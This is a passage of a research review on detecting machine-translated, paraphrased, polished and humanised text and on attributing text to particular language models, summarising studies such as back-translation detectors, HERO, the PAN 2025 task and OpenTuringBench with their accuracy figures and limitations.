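Machine translation shows most of the same marks more strongly. Reijnaers and Pouw (2024), in *GTNC*, summarise earlier findings that it has less varied words and word forms than human translation, follows the structure of the source more closely and keeps more traces of the source language. It is also more predictable. García-Romero, Esplà-Gomis and Sánchez-Martínez (2025), in *Automatic Machine Translation Detection Using a Surrogate Multilingual Translation Model*, found that a separate translation model consistently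 assigned higher probabilities to the words of machine translations than to those of human ones. Some marks are specific to particular systems. In the German texts studied in *Linguistic Features of Genre and Method Variation in Translation* (2017), the conjunction *so dass* ("so that") appeared 108 times in machine translations and 6 times in human ones.

Human and machine translations share some features, so a detector trained on machine translations and original human writing may learn to recognise translation in general and flag the work of human translators. To isolate the features specific to machine translation, researchers have to compare human and machine translations of the same sentences.

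Marks of translation do not prove that a text belongs to the translation family, because language models' own writing can also resemble a translation. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier labelled 60.2% of the texts that Gemini had written in German as translated. A native speaker who read a small sample of these texts labelled none of them as translated.

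### Translating the text again

Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Machine-Translated Text using Back Translation*, tried to detect machine translation by measuring how much a text changes when a program translates it into another language and back. The program tends to replace a person's wording with the wording it usually produces. Text that has already been through the program mostly has that wording, so another pass changes less. When they translated one human-written sentence into French and back three times, the first round trip changed the choice of words in seven places, the second in one and the third in none.

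The method has three steps:

1. Google Translate translates the suspect text into another language and back.
2. A program measures how much of the wording survived.
3. A classifier trained on texts of known origin uses that measurement to decide whether a person or a translator wrote the text.

The measure in the second step is BLEU, a score invented for grading translations. Let p₁ be the share of words in the new version that also occur in the old one, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to p₄. Then

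BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where B is 1 unless the new version is shorter than the old one, in which case it is a penalty below 1. The classifier receives seven scores of this kind, some for a single sequence length and some for several combined.

One of their examples is a sentence from the European Parliament, in a human English version and in Google's translation of the French version. Both were then translated into French and back into English. In the human sentence, "When" became "Once", "suitable" became "appropriate", "happy" became "pleased" and "viewpoint" became "point of view", among other changes. In Google's sentence, only "When" changed, to "Once". The counts below ignore punctuation.

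| Sequences that survived | Human sentence | Google's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 21 of 28 (0.75) | 24 of 25 (0.96) |
| Two words | 17 of 27 (0.63) | 23 of 24 (0.96) |
| Three words | 13 of 26 (0.50) | 22 of 23 (0.96) |
| Four words | 10 of 25 (0.40) | 21 of 22 (0.95) |
| BLEU | 0.55 | 0.96 |

The method was right on 75.0% of sentences from the Parliament, compared with 62.8% for the best earlier method, which was designed to catch fake reviews. It did better on back-translated sentences from film reviews, with 83.4% against 66.7%, probably because these had been through the translator twice.

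Spelling may have helped a little with the Parliament sentences. One change to the human sentence was from "finalised" to "finalized", and a human text looks more heavily altered whenever Google replaces a British spelling with an American one. This is unlikely to explain the result for the film reviews.

A more serious limitation is that the detector is less accurate when it uses the wrong language. On sentences that Google had translated from French, the best accuracy fell from 75.0% to 65.6% when the detector sent them through Spanish instead. On the back-translated reviews, it fell from 83.4% to 71.0%. The detector also always used Google, the program that had produced the translations.

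Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Translated Text Detection Through Text Similarity with Round-Trip Translation*, trained a separate BERT classifier for each of several combinations of translator and language. Given a new text, their program translates it into another language and back using each combination, finds the combination that changes the text least, and uses the classifier trained for that combination.

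They report that the new method was 86.9% accurate on film reviews that Google had translated into Russian and back, compared with 77.9% for an ordinary BERT classifier. Fourteen people who judged 100 reviews averaged 53.3%, close to guessing. The comparison with BERT is uneven, because the new method's two options included the correct combination of translator and language, while BERT had been trained only on text translated through German. BERT scored 85.2% when trained on the correct combination. Without that combination, the new method scored between 67% and 73%, worse than BERT under the same conditions. So the method works well when a text could have come from any of a few translators included in its training, but poorly when the translator is new.

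### The source language

Unlike freely generated text, a translation has a source language. Investigators may want to identify it, for example to look for the original of a plagiarised passage or to narrow down who wrote a threat.

Murauer, Tschuggnall and Specht (2021), in *On the Influence of Machine Translation on Language Origin Obfuscation*, used Google and Microsoft to translate sentences from nine languages into English, and added untranslated English as a tenth possible answer. On texts of 5 to 50 words, a classifier using sequences of one to four characters identified the original language correctly for 34% of Google's texts and 44% of Microsoft's, against 10% for guessing. On texts of more than 1,000 words, it was correct over 99% of the time.

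Subject matter may explain some of this. The sentences came from news, web pages and Wikipedia articles in each language, so the Korean ones presumably mentioned more Korean people and places. A classifier that uses sequences of characters can learn such names, but Murauer and colleagues could not determine which sequences had affected the classifications.

Reijnaers and Pouw removed most of that clue by replacing each word with its part of speech and grammatical details such as tense and number. They used Google's translations from 49 languages, plus original English, and kept sentence lengths similar. From one sentence, their classifier picked the right language 15.7% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing, and accuracy rose steadily as they combined its answers for more sentences. It tended to confuse related languages, which suggests that the structure of the source language survives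 translation.

Human translations also retain traces of their source language. Reijnaers and Pouw note that *Found in Translation* reports 75.6% accuracy in identifying the source language of human translations from 14 languages, using samples of about 1,000 tokens. Correctly identifying Turkish as a text's source language therefore does not show that a program translated it.

It isn't clear how well these results carry over from one translator to another. Reijnaers and Pouw used only Google, and Murauer and colleagues trained and tested each classifier on a single company's translations.

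### The translator

There is much less evidence on identifying the translator. In their 2021 study, Nguyen-Son and colleagues report 93.3% accuracy in choosing between Google and the Facebook system that won the 2019 translation contest. But they say that all of the test texts were Google's, so the figure measures only how often the method recognised Google's translations. A program that always answered "Google" would have scored 100% on this test, however often it mistook Facebook's translations for Google's.

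Murauer and colleagues report that two studies, from 2012 and 2014, identified which tool had translated a text. Google and Microsoft have since replaced their statistical systems with neural ones. Murauer and colleagues assumed that the tools were still recognisable, but did not test this.

Other researchers have trained detectors on one translator and tested them on another. This shows whether different translators leave different marks, but it doesn't identify the translator. The table covers news sentences translated from German into English, with human translations for comparison. The first four rows come from *Automatic Discrimination of Human and Neural Machine Translation in Multilingual Scenarios* (Chichirau, van Noord and Toral, 2023), and the last two from García-Romero and colleagues. Guessing gives 50%.

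| Trained on | Detector sees the German source | Tested on Google | Tested on DeepL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No | 65.6% | 57.4% |
| DeepL | No | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Google | Yes | 72.3% | 63.8% |
| DeepL | Yes | 72.7% | 72.0% |
| Google | Yes | 75.5% | 66.7% |
| DeepL | Yes | 72.9% | 72.5% |

Detectors trained on Google's translations lost eight or nine percentage points when tested on DeepL's, but those trained on DeepL's did about as well on Google's. This may be because Google's translations share most of DeepL's marks and have some extra ones, which a detector trained on Google's comes to rely on. If so, a classifier might be able to tell the two companies' translations apart, but neither study trained one to do so.

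Translations by language models can be harder to detect. García-Romero and colleagues tested detectors on Tower, a language model trained to follow translation instructions. For English to German, a detector trained on Opus-MT, a conventional translator, was 74.4% accurate on Opus-MT's output, 73.3% on that of M2M-100, a conventional system it had not seen, and 59.4% on Tower's. Training on Tower raised the last figure only to 60.7%, so Tower's translations were probably hard to detect because they were closer to human ones, not mainly because they were unfamiliar.

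In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) trained detectors on the output of four smaller open systems, then tested them on those systems and on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For single English sentences, the detectors caught 73–88% of translations by the four systems they were trained on and 63–77% of those by the other three. The other three were also stronger, but their unfamiliarity seems the likelier reason for the lower rates, because translation quality made little difference to these sentence-level detectors.

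Those rates overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the detectors also flagged many human translations. On medical sentences, the published scores for one detector, XLM-R, imply that it labelled about two-thirds of the human translations as machine-made. On medical passages of up to 300 tokens, it caught 93% of translations by the unfamiliar systems and labelled only about a quarter of the human ones as machine-made. On legislation, however, XLM-R did worse with longer passages.

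Yemanberhan and colleagues also asked the three chatbots to judge the texts. Given no examples, the chatbots identified only 14–30% of machine translations into English and 56–60% of those into Spanish. Six labelled examples did not improve their results overall. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models. The test is worth repeating because Claude Fable 5.2 has succeeded in naming the company behind ordinary generated text, but recognising translations may be harder because the source text determines so much of their content.

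None of these studies tried to name the translator from a list of current chatbots.

### When a detector flags translated human writing

Many students and scientists write in their own language and use a program to translate the text into English. Detectors built to find chatbot text usually have no separate label for such translations. The ideas and argument are the author's, but a machine chose the English words, so "human-written" and "machine-written" are both partly wrong. If a university treats "machine-written" as evidence of cheating, the author can be accused of cheating for using a translation program.

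In *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023) measured how often 14 detectors wrongly classified human-written texts as machine-written. Nine researchers each wrote one text in English and another in their own language, which DeepL or Google then translated into English. A verdict that a text was at least partly or probably machine-written counted as a false accusation. The rate of false accusations was 2.4% for the texts written in English and 11.1% for the translated ones.

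GPTZero accounted for much of the increase. It flagged three of the nine English texts and six of the nine translated ones. The other 13 detectors flagged none of the English texts, but they flagged translated texts in 8 of 117 tests, or about 7%. These rates are rough because there were only nine texts of each kind, but the increase was not confined to GPTZero.

Turnitin and Compilatio correctly classified all nine translated texts as human-written and had the best overall scores in the study. Content at Scale also got all nine right, but only because it never labelled any text as machine-written, including those ChatGPT had produced.

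Detectors have improved since 2023. Epoch AI tested three of them on 495 passages written by humans before ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. This suggests that GPTZero now raises far fewer false alarms, but the test did not include translated writing. Translate a Book with AI, a website with a commercial interest in the answer, reports that Pangram rated a human text translated by Google as 100% human. That was an informal check and is weak evidence of how often Pangram would make a mistake.

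Authors can't necessarily avoid the risk by writing in English themselves and paying a human editor. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. Editing lowered the machine-writing scores from some of its 13 detectors and raised those from others, and for seven detectors the shift was large enough to matter in practice. A university that wants to know how a detector scores translated work would need to test it on translations of texts that it can confirm people wrote in the languages its students use.

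## Telling translation, paraphrase and generation apart when one model does all three

A separate label for translation might protect people who write in one language and publish in another from false accusations. But the translator may now be a chatbot that also paraphrases and writes from scratch, in which case the family label identifies the task rather than the program. In RuATD, most models did only one task, so a classifier could often infer the task from the model. When one model does all three, the classifier has to recognise the task from its effects on the text.

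Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real, Fake, or Manipulated?*, trained a detector called HERO to tell translation, paraphrase and generation apart, using only text from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3. HERO distinguished the three almost perfectly in new texts by Llama-3, but much less well in texts by other models.

### Eight versions of each article

The researchers used New York Times articles published between 2010 and 2018, with 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. They kept each original as the human version and had the model produce seven more.

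| Label | What the model received | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Human | – | – |
| Generated | The title | Write an article with about as many sentences as the original |
| Paraphrased | The human article | Paraphrase it |
| Humanised | The generated article | Make it sound "more natural and human-written" |
| Translated (Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, one label each) | The human article | Translate it into that language, then back into English |

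Llama-3 often opened with a phrase such as "Here is the polished version", so the detector's input began at the second sentence.

All eight versions came from the same article, so the subject was a poor clue to the label, which is an advantage over some earlier studies of source language. However, the "translations from Chinese" are English articles translated into Chinese and back, rather than texts originally written by Chinese authors. Wang and colleagues warn that back-translation may add noise that makes these texts easier to detect, and in the Russian data, back-translations were easier to detect than translations.

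Humanising is a kind of paraphrase, because the model rewrites an existing text. It has its own label because that text also came from a machine, and because the request may suggest that someone wants to hide its origin.

### The extra loss and the length specialists

HERO is built on DistilBERT. Like other classifiers, it learns by reducing a loss, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. Wang and colleagues added two more losses for the labels that are easiest to confuse:

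L = L_all + λ (L_generated/humanised + L_translated)

The first term covers all eight labels. The second applies only to generated and humanised texts and compares only those two labels. The third applies only to translated texts and compares only the four languages.

Suppose a text went through Russian, and the classifier gives 0.30 to Russian, 0.50 to the other three languages together and 0.20 to everything else. The main loss is −ln 0.30, or 1.20. Among the four languages, Russian has 0.30/0.80, or 0.375, so the third term is −ln 0.375, or 0.98. If the classifier moved the remaining 0.20 to the four languages in proportion to their current shares, the main loss would fall but the third term would stay the same. The third term falls only if the classifier gets better at telling Russian from the other three languages. The best value of λ was just 0.01.

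The extra losses raised DistilBERT's mean average precision (mAP), averaged over five models, from 43.3 to 46.0 out of 100 on articles from four other news outlets. A more obvious design, which uses one classifier to choose the broad kind of text and another to choose the subtype, scored only 31.5, worse than DistilBERT with no hierarchy. Wang and colleagues argue that the two stages need careful balancing, and that a balance suited to the training data fails on unfamiliar texts.

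The other addition deals with text length. A classifier for short texts has to respond to weaker signals than one for long texts, so the researchers trained separate classifiers for different maximum lengths. They found that three, for 128, 256 and 512 tokens, were generally enough. HERO averages the predictions of all its specialists, whatever the length of the text.

### Recognising the job depended on knowing the model

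HERO had a mean average precision (mAP) of 98.3 on Llama-3's versions of New York Times articles it had not seen. When four unfamiliar models performed the same tasks on articles from that newspaper, its mAP was between about 42 and 77. It also fell to 64.2 on Llama-3's versions of articles from the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post. Ranking the texts at random would score about 12.5.

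| Source of the human texts | Llama-3 (familiar) | Qwen-1.5 | ChatGLM-3 | Average of all five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times (familiar) | 98.3 | 44.1 | 50.5 | 62.3 |
| Four other news outlets | 64.2 | 39.0 | 42.2 | 47.7 |
| Reuters | 84.5 | 48.6 | 50.9 | 57.0 |
| Wikipedia | 72.2 | 38.0 | 35.5 | 45.9 |
| Creative writing | 73.7 | 47.1 | 39.1 | 50.7 |
| Student essays | 60.1 | 38.2 | 33.1 | 40.6 |

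HERO had mostly learned how Llama-3's translations of New York Times articles differ from its paraphrases of them, and little of this carried over to other models. The four other classifiers in the study scored between 81 and 97 on Llama-3's New York Times texts but between 39 and 48 on those by Qwen-1.5 and ChatGLM-3, so the design of HERO is not to blame. The classifier trained on SpinBot had a similar problem with a new spinner, but it only had to detect whether a text was spun. HERO had to identify which task the model had performed, and it confused the tasks when the model changed.

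Training the classifier on only one model's text may exaggerate the problem. A classifier trained on translations and paraphrases from ten models might learn what the translations have in common, but Wang and colleagues did not try this.

For unfamiliar models, HERO's results depended on the quality of the translation. On New York Times articles, its mAP was 64.6 for the worst third or so of these models' translations, but only 26.4 for the middle group and 27.3 for the best. For Llama-3 it was above 95 in all three groups. So HERO could recognise an unfamiliar model's translations only when they were bad. This is discouraging, because all five models are now old and current chatbots presumably produce fewer bad translations.

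Wang and colleagues also report that HERO distinguishes the source languages accurately even for unfamiliar models, but its accuracy can't be near-perfect for all of those models. The four languages are half of the labels, so perfect scores on them alone would give a mAP of 50, and on the four other news outlets HERO scored only 39.0 for Qwen-1.5 and 42.2 for ChatGLM-3. HERO most often confused the labels "generated" and "humanised", despite the extra loss meant to separate them.

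### Short texts and fewer labels

On the same four outlets, HERO's average mAP was 30.8 for texts cut to 32 tokens, 34.8 for 50 tokens, 43.4 for 128 and 47.6 for 512. Using only the specialist for the matching length was about one point better on the shorter texts and several points worse on the longest. Every method did worse at 256 tokens than at 128, and the study does not explain why. HERO performs poorly on posts of about two dozen words, even when the model is Llama-3 (36.4).

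The researchers also tried four labels: human, generated, paraphrased and translated. HERO averaged 48.2, compared with 45.3 for a DistilBERT trained on those four labels directly. The researchers conclude that learning the source languages helps a classifier recognise translation, even when the task doesn't require identifying the language. But some of the gain may come from HERO's length specialists.

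With eight labels HERO had averaged 47.7 on these texts, so halving the number of labels hardly changed the score, although random ranking would now get 25 instead of 12.5. For Llama-3 the score fell from 64.2 to 52.5. Unlike accuracy, mAP can fall when labels are merged, because it gives each label equal weight. Llama-3's score probably fell because translation, which HERO recognised best in its texts, made up half of the eight labels but only a quarter of the four.

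### Earlier labels for polishing and humanising

HERO extended the four labels of an older detector from *LLM-DetectAIve* (Abassy, Elozeiri and colleagues, 2024). Those labels were human-written, machine-generated, human-written then machine-polished, and machine-written then machine-humanised. The older detector's training data included about 303,000 new texts from models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and several versions of Llama 3. Its best classifier was 95.7% accurate on the kinds of text it was trained on.

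That detector was trained on text from many models, so its results on new data help show whether more variety in training solves HERO's problem. On English-language test essays and versions of them by Llama 3.1, it was 66.9% accurate. This was a fairly mild test, since the training data already contained student essays and text from a closely related model. On MixSet, where both the subjects and the models were new to it, it was 60.1% accurate. That is less than the 66.7% it would have scored by labeling every text "polished", since two-thirds of MixSet consists of polished texts. Variety may have helped, but evidently not enough. The result doesn't show whether the new subjects or the new models lowered accuracy more.

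The instructions behind the two middle labels were very similar. One polishing prompt was "Paraphrase the provided text", and one humanising prompt was to rephrase the text so that it was easy to understand and personable. The labels differ mainly in whether a person or a machine wrote the input, so a classifier has to infer the source of the original text from the rewritten version.

### The PAN contest on human and machine collaboration

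PAN, a long-running series of text forensics contests, set a harder version of the problem in 2025. *Overview of the "Voight-Kampff" Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes six labels for the ways people and models can share the writing of a text. Teams trained on about 289,000 texts, and the test used about 141,000 from other collections, many of them by models that were not in the training data.

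The winning team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. The fine-tuned model had a macro-F1 of 0.65 and an accuracy of 74%, while the organisers' RoBERTa had a macro-F1 of 0.48. The table shows the winning model's results for each label.

| True label | Training texts | Correct | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 75,270 | 63% | Polished (33%) |
| Human-written, then machine-polished | 95,398 | 85% | Humanised (6%) |
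| Machine-written, then machine-humanised | 91,232 | 68% | Polished (24%) |
| Human opening, machine continuation | 10,740 | 74% | Humanised (13%) |
| Deeply mixed | 14,910 | 95% | Polished (2%) |
| Machine-written, then human-edited | 1,368 | 2% | Polished (39%) |

"Polished" and "humanised" both mean that a model rewrote a finished text. With the two labels merged, the winner recognised 92% of such texts. It was much better at detecting that a machine had rewritten a text than at identifying who wrote the original. But it also labelled a third of the purely human texts as polished, which would be a serious fault in a school that bans polishing.

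No team correctly identified more than 10% of the human-edited machine texts, partly because there were few training examples. The high score for deeply mixed text may overstate how well the systems recognize it, because every such text in the test came from one collection.

Scores also depended heavily on the kind of document. The winner was 97% accurate on one set of peer reviews, but 40% accurate on a small set of emails, reports, rebuttals and other everyday writing that the organisers collected from their own work. No team reached 48% on that set.

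*Unibuc - NLP at "Voight-Kampff" Generative AI Detection PAN 2025* (Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu, 2025) describes one of the weaker entries, which shows more clearly how an unfamiliar model can affect these labels. The classifier's macro-F1 on the development data was 0.84 without one collection that was absent from training and 0.59 with it. On the final test it was 0.43. The classifier labelled as polished 11,793 texts that a person had begun and Llama 2 had continued. Llama 2 and the collection were both absent from training, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to each.

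PAN did not repeat this task the following year, according to *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), although it had attracted many entries.

### Harmless and harmful uses

Wang and colleagues want these labels because many uses of language models are harmless. Correcting an article's grammar or translating it should not change the author's claims, but an article that a model wrote from a title may contain invented facts. A moderator who could recognise polished and translated texts could check only the generated ones.

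Detectors that label text only as human or AI-generated make these uses hard to tell apart. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) reports that detectors classified 46% of human texts as AI-generated after Llama 2 had polished them, and 23% after DeepSeek-V3 had, so an author's risk of a false accusation depended on which model polished the draft. Detectors often classified texts as AI-generated even after very light polishing.

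Rules also distinguish between these uses. Abassy and colleagues note that polishing is usually acceptable in academic papers but not in students' essays. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Actor*, add that policies on academic writing often allow polishing without disclosure but prohibit humanising text to get past a detector. A detector that only labels text as human or machine can't help apply these rules.

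However, we can infer little about intent from the operation. A propagandist can write a false story by hand and have a chatbot translate it into ten languages, and a shop can generate accurate product descriptions. Even the label "humanised" is ambiguous, because someone who asks for more natural prose may never have heard of detectors. Wang and colleagues claim only that their labels give some insight into potential intent, and they could not test even that with their data, because they commissioned all the machine texts themselves.

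The labels could still help a moderator, who doesn't need to know the intent to decide which texts to check first. A weak connection between operation and harm would be enough for that, if the labels were reasonably accurate. On the four unfamiliar news outlets, HERO caught 39% of texts on average when its threshold allowed 5% false alarms. If these rates applied to the "generated" label, and 100 articles out of 1,000 were generated, HERO would flag 39 of them along with 45 others. Of the flagged articles, 46% would then be generated, compared with 10% of all articles. That would be useful for deciding what to check first but far too unreliable for accusing anyone. Wang and colleagues strongly discourage using HERO without human supervision.

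Treating one label as harmless also gives people a reason to try to get it. If moderators ignored translations, a propagandist could generate an article and then translate it. In a companion contest to PAN's in 2025, teams tried to fool detectors that answered only "human" or "machine". The two most successful attempts both translated text into another language and back. On average, the detectors missed 61% of the texts in the attempt using Qwen3-8B and 63% in the one using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. HERO has no label for generated text that has been machine-translated, because all of its translations began as human articles.

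### Blurred borders

One way to handle such combinations is to attribute a text's composition and its final wording separately. Li and colleagues' detector, RACE, attempts this for the same four labels as LLM-DetectAIve. RACE divides a text into clauses and records how they relate, for example whether one elaborates on another or gives its cause. In their data, human authors more often attributed statements to sources and placed events in time, while machine-generated text contained more elaboration and causal explanation. These patterns largely survived rewriting. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical proportions of each relation, human texts scored 0.92 when compared with their polished versions and 0.84 when compared with machine-generated texts.

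With 1% false alarms, RACE caught 84% of polished texts and 75% of humanised ones. Its average over the four labels was 83%, but when the researchers left one type of writing out of the training data, the average on that type was between 31% (creative writing) and 76% (scientific papers). The structure of the argument may therefore be a better guide to who composed a text, but the method still depends on training with similar writing.

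The boundaries between some categories are unclear even to someone who knows exactly how a text was written. In the everyday writing that PAN's organisers collected, people wrote drafts, had GPT-4o polish them, and then edited the result. None of the six labels describes that sequence exactly.

The line between polishing and rewriting is also partly arbitrary. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, define four degrees of AI involvement: none, low (surface edits), high (a reorganised text) and full. They checked the middle two by counting the character edits between each version and its original, scaled for length. A cutoff separated low from high in at least 90% of cases, but it was 0.23 for GPT's news articles and 0.68 for Claude's short stories. So no single amount of change marked the border even with the original available,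 and a detector normally sees only the final text.

Zhao and colleagues argue that involvement is a property of the writing process, which detector scores cannot directly recover. Accordingly, when they ran a lightly polished text through a strong paraphrasing program, they kept the label "low", reasoning that the rewording did not change how the text had originally been produced. Someone who labelled texts by the last operation would call the same text a paraphrase. Both labels are defensible, but a classifier trained on one convention would mislabel such texts under the other.

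When human and machine passages alternate in a text, a classifier can label each part separately. DagPap24 labelled individual words, and *LLMTrace* (Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues, 2025) provides about 27,700 mixed texts in English and Russian, with the machine's passages marked to the character. Such labels work when each passage has one writer, but they help less with a translation or a thorough polish, where every sentence has a person's content and a machine's wording.

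## Whether a model can still be recognised after rewriting or translation

When GPT-4o mini paraphrases an article that Claude wrote, the ideas come from Claude and most of the wording comes from GPT-4o mini. Either model can therefore be the correct attribution, depending on whether the classifier is meant to identify which model composed the article or which one worded it. In one study, classifiers identified the original model after a paraphrase more than 90% of the time, while in another, the F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.33. The main reason for the difference appears to be that the successful classifiers were trained on paraphrased texts and the others were not.

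### Five chatbots and three kinds of rewriting

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all since replaced by newer models. They fine-tuned a language model on 10,000 answers per chatbot and tested it on the rest. It identified the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

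To find out which features of the answers identified each chatbot, the researchers altered the answers in several ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version. The last three rows of the table show the results for answers rewritten by another model, such as GPT-4o mini.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
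| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| Paraphrases | 91.4% |
| Translations into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

Word choice evidently accounts for much of what makes a model recognisable, since shuffling the words lowered accuracy by only about six percentage points more than removing the punctuation and formatting did. Many of the most useful words and phrases link or introduce statements, such as ChatGPT's "certainly" and "overall" and Claude's "according to" and "based on". Formatting also helps identify a model. ChatGPT often put the key points of a numbered list in bold, while Claude tended to use plain lists.

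Sun and colleagues concluded from the paraphrase and translation results that meaning matters more than the exact choice of words. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because a paraphrase or translation also keeps the order of the points, the approximate length and probably much of the formatting, and formatting alone gave 73.1% accuracy. A one-paragraph summary removes most of these, so the 58.1% accuracy on summaries, still nearly three times the rate for guessing, is a better estimate of what content contributes by itself.

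Modarres and colleagues found that paraphrasing with GPT-4o mini lowered their classifier's accuracy from 81% to 72%. When they also removed the formatting, punctuation, capital letters and up to 15 words from each end of the paraphrases, accuracy fell to 56%, still far above chance. This suggests that some of the recognisable traits that survive a paraphrase are layout and stock openings that the rewriter left alone, but a good deal of what survives lies elsewhere in the text.

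### When the classifier has not seen the rewriter's work

An investigator seldom knows which program rewrote a text, or whether any did. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, tested classifiers with and without this information. Seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b, wrote passages about financial risk, and other models rewrote them in four ways. The table gives the accuracy of a classifier that used short sequences of characters. Guessing at random among the seven models would be right 14% of the time.

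| Type of rewriting | Trained on originals only | Trained on this type too | Trained on the other three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into another language and back | 96.3% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 51.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Imitation of companies' annual reports | 49.0% | 99.3% | 83.4% |
| Rewriting to hide the source | 44.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The paraphrases still contained enough information to identify the original model, but a classifier trained only on originals could not use it. This explains much of the disagreement between the studies. However, the scores near 100% may be too high, because the passages all covered one subject and came from similar prompts, and Armstrong does not say whether versions of the same passage could appear in both the training and test data.

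A classifier that has not seen such rewriting can also be confidently wrong. Armstrong let one classifier decline to answer when several sources were plausible. It declined on 94% of the paraphrases and named a single wrong source for 0.3%. But on the imitations of annual reports, it named a single wrong source for 41% of the passages, and for 86% of those by one of the seven models. Letting a classifier decline therefore protects against some kinds of rewriting but not others.

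### Temperature, model size and mixed text

La Cava and Tagarelli's benchmark, OpenTuringBench, tests several other changes to a text. They gave HuffPost headlines to seven open models, now old, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. Their detector had to attribute each article to one of these models or to human journalists. They trained it only on articles the models had generated with default settings. The table compares its accuracy with that of ATLAS, the likelihood method of Ko and colleagues, which had the best later score on every changed test in the table.

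| Test articles | Detector of 2025 | ATLAS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same settings as in training | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 98.3% | – |
| Temperature 1.0 | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Larger versions of Llama and Qwen | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Each model rewrote its own article | 87.7% | 98.8% |
| A model revised a human article | 31.5% | 41.9% for both mixed types |
| A model continued a human article | 23.8% | 41.9% for both mixed types |

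Ko and colleagues give only one figure for temperature. It probably refers to a temperature of 1.0, because the 2025 detector scored 84.4% when they ran it on the same test.

The drop at a temperature of 1.0 is larger than one might expect. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five temperatures between 0 and 1 Llama 3.1 had used, and it was right only 38% of the time, against 20% for guessing. If temperature changes a text so little, it should not confuse an attribution method much. Temperature may affect some other models in OpenTuringBench more than it affects Llama, but neither study tests this.

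Self-rewriting is a useful comparison because the same model writes and rewords the article, so the correct attribution is clear. ATLAS, the best method, lost only one percentage point in this test, which suggests that the losses in other experiments come mainly from the second model's own style.

Both methods did far worse on mixtures of human and machine writing. On articles that a person began and a model continued, the 2025 detector's F1 was only 0.15. The benchmark apparently counts only the model as the right answer, so a classifier that answers "human" gets no credit. Some of the low score may therefore come from requiring a single answer for text with two sources. Ko and colleagues suggest that future work should identify which source contributed each part of a mixed text.

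Detectors also once had serious trouble with types of text they weren't trained on. The 2025 detector, trained on news, was 54.8% accurate on essays. On OpenTuringBench's out-of-distribution test, ATLAS reached 95.7%, while the next best method reached 62.2%. Mixed text is now the clearest unsolved problem in the benchmark.

### From one language to another

A model might also be recognisable when it writes in another language itself, rather than having a finished text translated by a second program. *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (La Cava, Macko and colleagues, 2025) used news articles in 18 languages, written by human journalists and seven models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The best classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.93 when trained on all 18 languages. The best overall score was 0.43 after training on English alone, 0.56 after Spanish and 0.68 after Russian.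 Guessing would give about 0.125.

The next table shows how the scores of one of the best classifiers, a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, varied between languages.

| Test language | Trained on Spanish | Trained on Russian | Trained on all 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| German | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Czech | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Bulgarian | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Greek | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
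| Arabic | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| Chinese | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.85 |

A classifier's training carries over best to related languages, and language family seems to matter more than alphabet. Czech shares its alphabet with Spanish but is more closely related to Russian, and the classifier did better on Czech after training on Russian than after training on Spanish. Very little of what it learned carried over to Chinese.

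La Cava and colleagues think Russian is a good training language because its many word endings push a classifier towards deeper patterns. But eight of the 18 languages are Slavic, which favours Russian in the average. Russian had little or no advantage over Spanish for unrelated languages, at least with the Qwen3-4B classifier. On the nine languages that are neither Slavic nor Spanish, the classifier averaged 0.53 after training on Russian and 0.52 after training on Spanish. For a fixed amount of training data, a mixture of English, Spanish and Russian gave the best result, with an overall macro-F1 of 0.72.

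The strongest classifiers often misattributed texts in unfamiliar languages to a model called OPT after training on English, and to one called Eagle after training on Russian. An investigator who applied an English-trained classifier to Hungarian posts, for example, could wrongly conclude that one model wrote most of them.

Some kinds of evidence carry over between languages better than others. Modarres and colleagues trained classifiers on answers in English, Chinese or Persian and tested them on answers in another of the three. Averaged over the six language pairings, accuracy was about 30% for formatting and structure, 31% for numerical representations of meaning, and 20% for vocabulary statistics and grammar, compared with 12.5% for guessing. They left out features based on particular words, which are of little use in a language with a different script.

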